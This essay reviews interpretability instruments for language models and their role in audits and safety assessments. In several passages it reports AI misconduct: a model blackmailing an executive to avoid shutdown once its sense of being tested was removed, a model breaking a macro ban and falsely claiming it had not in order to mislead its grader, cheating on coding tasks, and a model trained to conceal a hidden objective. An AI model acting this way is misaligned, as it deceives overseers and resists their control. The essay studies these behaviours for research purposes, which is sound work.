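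However, false statements can still carry the right information. If a passage is about a Korean dynasty, the reconstructor can still identify the dynasty from a text that names the wrong king. The experiments fit this explanation. Deleting true claims generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim on the right subject did more harm than deleting an irrelevant one. The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it can add its own inferences to what the activation contains.

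Regnault's test could be applied here by training several NLAs on the same layer, each from different practice summaries, and keeping only the claims on which they agree. This would remove claims that came from only one set of summaries. A shared tendency to guess could still produce agreement, as the shared random seed may have done for the Gemma SAEs.

### Words the model is ready to produce

Anthropic's other instrument measures what an activation does to the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. They compute the Jacobian from one layer's activation to the final layer's activations, at the same token and later ones, and average it over 1,000 texts. With J for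 this average and U for the matrix that turns final activations into scores for tokens, the reading is

softmax(U × norm(J h)),

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words and parts of words.

The averaging matters because an activation has different effects in different texts. For example, moving the activation along some direction might raise the score of "spider" by 0.3 in every text, but raise the score of "eight" by 0.6 only in the one text out of three that asks about legs. The averages would be 0.3 and 0.2, so the lens would associate the direction mainly with "spider".

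This ranking passes a symmetry test that SAEs fail. If someone applied an invertible matrix A to the layer's activations and the next layers undid it, the activation h would become A h and the Jacobian J would become J A⁻¹. Their product would still be J h, so the ranking wouldn't change.

Each word has its own direction, called its J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all activations that are combinations of a few of these vectors, typically no more than 25. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the brain has, a small store of information that many processes can use and that people can report. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

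The J-lens is defined by effects on output, so the link between its readings and what the model reports is partly built in. It is more surprising that the concepts it detects also play a role in unspoken reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens reading although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

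The spider vector is unlikely to have worked only because it contained a little of "8", since swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. The vectors also were not fitted to these questions, so the results don't depend on the kind of flexible map that can match any algorithm to any network.

To test whether the J-space has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for concepts without using the lens, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder.

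| Measurement | Part inside the J-space | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, directions for reportable concepts | 6–7% | about 93% |
| Swapped concept reaches the top five when the model names what it had in mind | 59% | 5% |
| Share of variance, directions for unspoken steps in reasoning | about 10–15% | about 85–90% |
| Answer changes to fit the swapped step | 61% | 28% |

Holding the J-space fixed reduced the 28 percent to 6 percent, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space in later layers.

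These figures also show a weakness in the reward for NLAs. The J-space never accounts for more than about 10 percent of the variance in whole activations, so a text could reach an FVE of 0.8 while omitting what the model is about to use in its reasoning. Similarly, SAEs could reconstruct synthetic activations well without finding all their features.

The J-lens can also miss information, so a word's absence from the reading doesn't show that the model lacks the information, or even that it isn't using it. For example, Claude can break lines at the correct width while no number appears in the reading. When Claude was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where Claude broke the line.

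A word can also appear in the readings without affecting the model's output. After Claude read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer about a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When Claude was asked to continue the passage instead, it still wrote in Spanish after the swap, although "Spanish" appeared in the readings about as often. The J-lens therefore has to be combined with an intervention to meet Harding's condition that the network uses the information.

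Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that, if a model reasons with things it might say, teaching it what to say when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. They trained Haiku 4.5 to answer requests for reflection with ethical reflections. They then tested it on transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug and had to report its progress, without asking it to reflect. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On another test of deception, removing such vectors undid only part of the improvement.

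Predicting a new result is much stronger evidence than a list of convincing words, but most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They note that the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

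Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't need anyone to propose a particular concept, but its readings can only be entries in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", for example, appears only as "prompt" and "injection". The lens therefore can't discover a concept for which people have no word, or test whether networks have concepts that humans don't. Its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

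### Looking for a planted objective

In a blind audit, investigators look for a property that someone else has planted in a model, without knowing what it is. Their findings can then be checked against a known answer, at least for that property. Samuel Marks and others created a model with a hidden objective and tested whether teams with different kinds of access to the model could identify the objective.

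One model based on Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and answers that don't tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

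Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the earlier audit. Agents that could use an NLA and talk to the model found the cause without access to its training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say earlier success had depended on. In a typical case, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA texts describing it as a known bias of reward models.

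SAEs didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected it to the other habits. The NLA improved the results of agents that could search all the training data, though it didn't help agents find significantly more of the habits. It didn't improve the results of agents that could search only the early training documents, which often found the fictitious study there almost immediately. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but never reward models.

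Another difficulty in treating this as a measurement is that the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It might have supplied the study's name from memory when the activation indicated only something about chocolate. That matters little to an auditor who wants to learn the secret, but it leaves uncertain what the activation represents.

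Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the same kind of model. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared there in a comparison model without the objective. But the test wasn't blind, because the researchers knew which two words to count. Someone who didn't know might have overlooked them among "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

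They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared when it began to answer ordinary requests for code. Many of these words had already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before its reinforcement learning on programming tasks. They might therefore reflect the content of those documents rather than an intention to cheat.

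### Readings in safety assessments

AI developers publish system cards, documents that describe a model and the tests they ran before releasing it. Readings from inside the model have influenced several of these assessments, though the amount of other evidence supporting them varied.

In the best-supported case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA texts referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the explanation without relying on the NLA.

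In another test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a code-running tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and they referred to deception only when it was reporting the result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features influence a particular output, supported the interpretation that it had calculated the answer early.

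In what appears to be the same kind of scenario, the J-lens returned "hiding" before the tool gave its wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described the tool's output as private, although the word alone would suggest a plan to deceive.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more troubling case, in which the model used a macro despite instructions prohibiting them and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. NLA texts described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. The script shows that the claim was false, but the evidence for the motive comes mainly from the NLA texts.

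Developers also want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might behave better if it does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 percent of cases.

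Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with the J-lens, using an invented scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When they removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They compared these runs with an unaltered model, so some of the 13 attempts might have come from altering the model at all, rather than from removing those particular vectors.

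A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA texts from 50 random tokens of each answer by Opus 4.6 and counted the answer as "aware" if any text referred to an evaluation. This flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of answers in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The number of flagged answers generally rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away or made the prompts more realistic.

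A count of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20 percent of the time, because taking 100 tokens instead of 50 could raise the count but never lower it. At best, the counts can be used to rank conditions. Even this can fail, because in the blackmail scenario the count was lower than the share of answers in which the model openly wrote that it was being tested.

### Numbers, directions, curves and sentences

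Wentworth left open what kind of data structure a pragmascope should return, and the newer instruments return different kinds. A probe returns a number, an SAE a list of directions with strengths, the J-lens a ranking of words, and an NLA a paragraph. A paragraph can express relations that a list can't. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them.

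Deciding whether two paragraphs give the same reading is harder. To count references to evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a language model to grade every text. They checked it on 186 texts that two of them had graded by hand, and its grades matched theirs in 97 percent of cases. The grader seems reliable for this question, but each new question would need its own check.

The interpretability company Goodfire thinks that words and separate directions both leave out something essential. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, it argues that the proper form for many concepts is a curve or a curved surface. Language models, for example, arrange the months in a loop. If January is at (1, 0) on a circle and each month is 30 degrees further on, July is at (−1, 0). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0, 0), which is equally far from all twelve months, while the midpoint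 along the curve is April or October, depending on the direction.

To show that this affects behaviour, Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next picture of a car moving in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. Moving an activation along the curve made the predicted car move smoothly over the hills, but moving it in a straight line produced garbled pictures, or made the car jump to another place when the line crossed the curve.

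Goodfire also found a surface in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Twenty-three SAE features cover parts of it, with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Token 'Nor' starting words". The individual features may be accurate, but none of the labels mentions rhyme, so the list as a whole misses the concept. This resembles the planes that different SAEs divide in different ways.

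The argument against relying only on separate directions is convincing for months and positions, which have a natural order, but it is weaker as a general rule. The car network is tiny, and its designers knew the car's position in every picture. Subtracting a single direction was also enough to expose behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 that the tests had missed. Curves need the same care as other readings, because a linear change to the layer can stretch the circle of months into an ellipse. This changes the distances between months but keeps their order, so the order is safer to report.

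### Usefulness or general laws

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it no longer aims to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and now works directly on problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which have clear results and stand in for the real goal. The team also advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probes, and designing new ones only if those fail.

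The team argues mainly from its experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that nobody knew how much accuracy was enough, or what a better score would allow anyone to do. The team learned more by testing the specific prediction that probes built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was largely false. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda uses Sonnet 4.5 as his example of what works, because simple steering was more effective there than complex methods.

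One commenter replied that scientists rarely make important discoveries by asking which work will be useful within ten years, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before developing them. Another answered that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls judging interpretability tools by a chosen safety measure "quietly broken". Goodfire takes Darwin as its model and hopes that AI agents will soon collect enough facts about networks for people to work out "the general laws of thought".

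The history of thermometers supports Google DeepMind's view on timing, since people made useful thermometers long before they had a theory of heat. But those thermometers were useful partly because Regnault and others tested whether they agreed with each other, even when nobody needed to know a particular temperature. A proxy task may never require such a test. An NLA that supplied the name of the Oxford study from its own memory would pass the audit, and its users would have no reason to look for the mistake until they tried it on a model whose secret wasn't already in the NLA's memory.

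The figure of 8 percent for Sonnet 4.5 has a similar problem. It was enough to show, without a theory of concepts, that the original tests had missed something, but it isn't necessarily an accurate estimate of how the model behaves outside tests. The figure is too high if the direction that Anthropic's researchers subtracted also makes the model more cautious, and it may be too low if the model still partly recognized the test. The post describes the correction as partial, so some recognition probably remained, but nobody can say how much without knowing what that direction represents.
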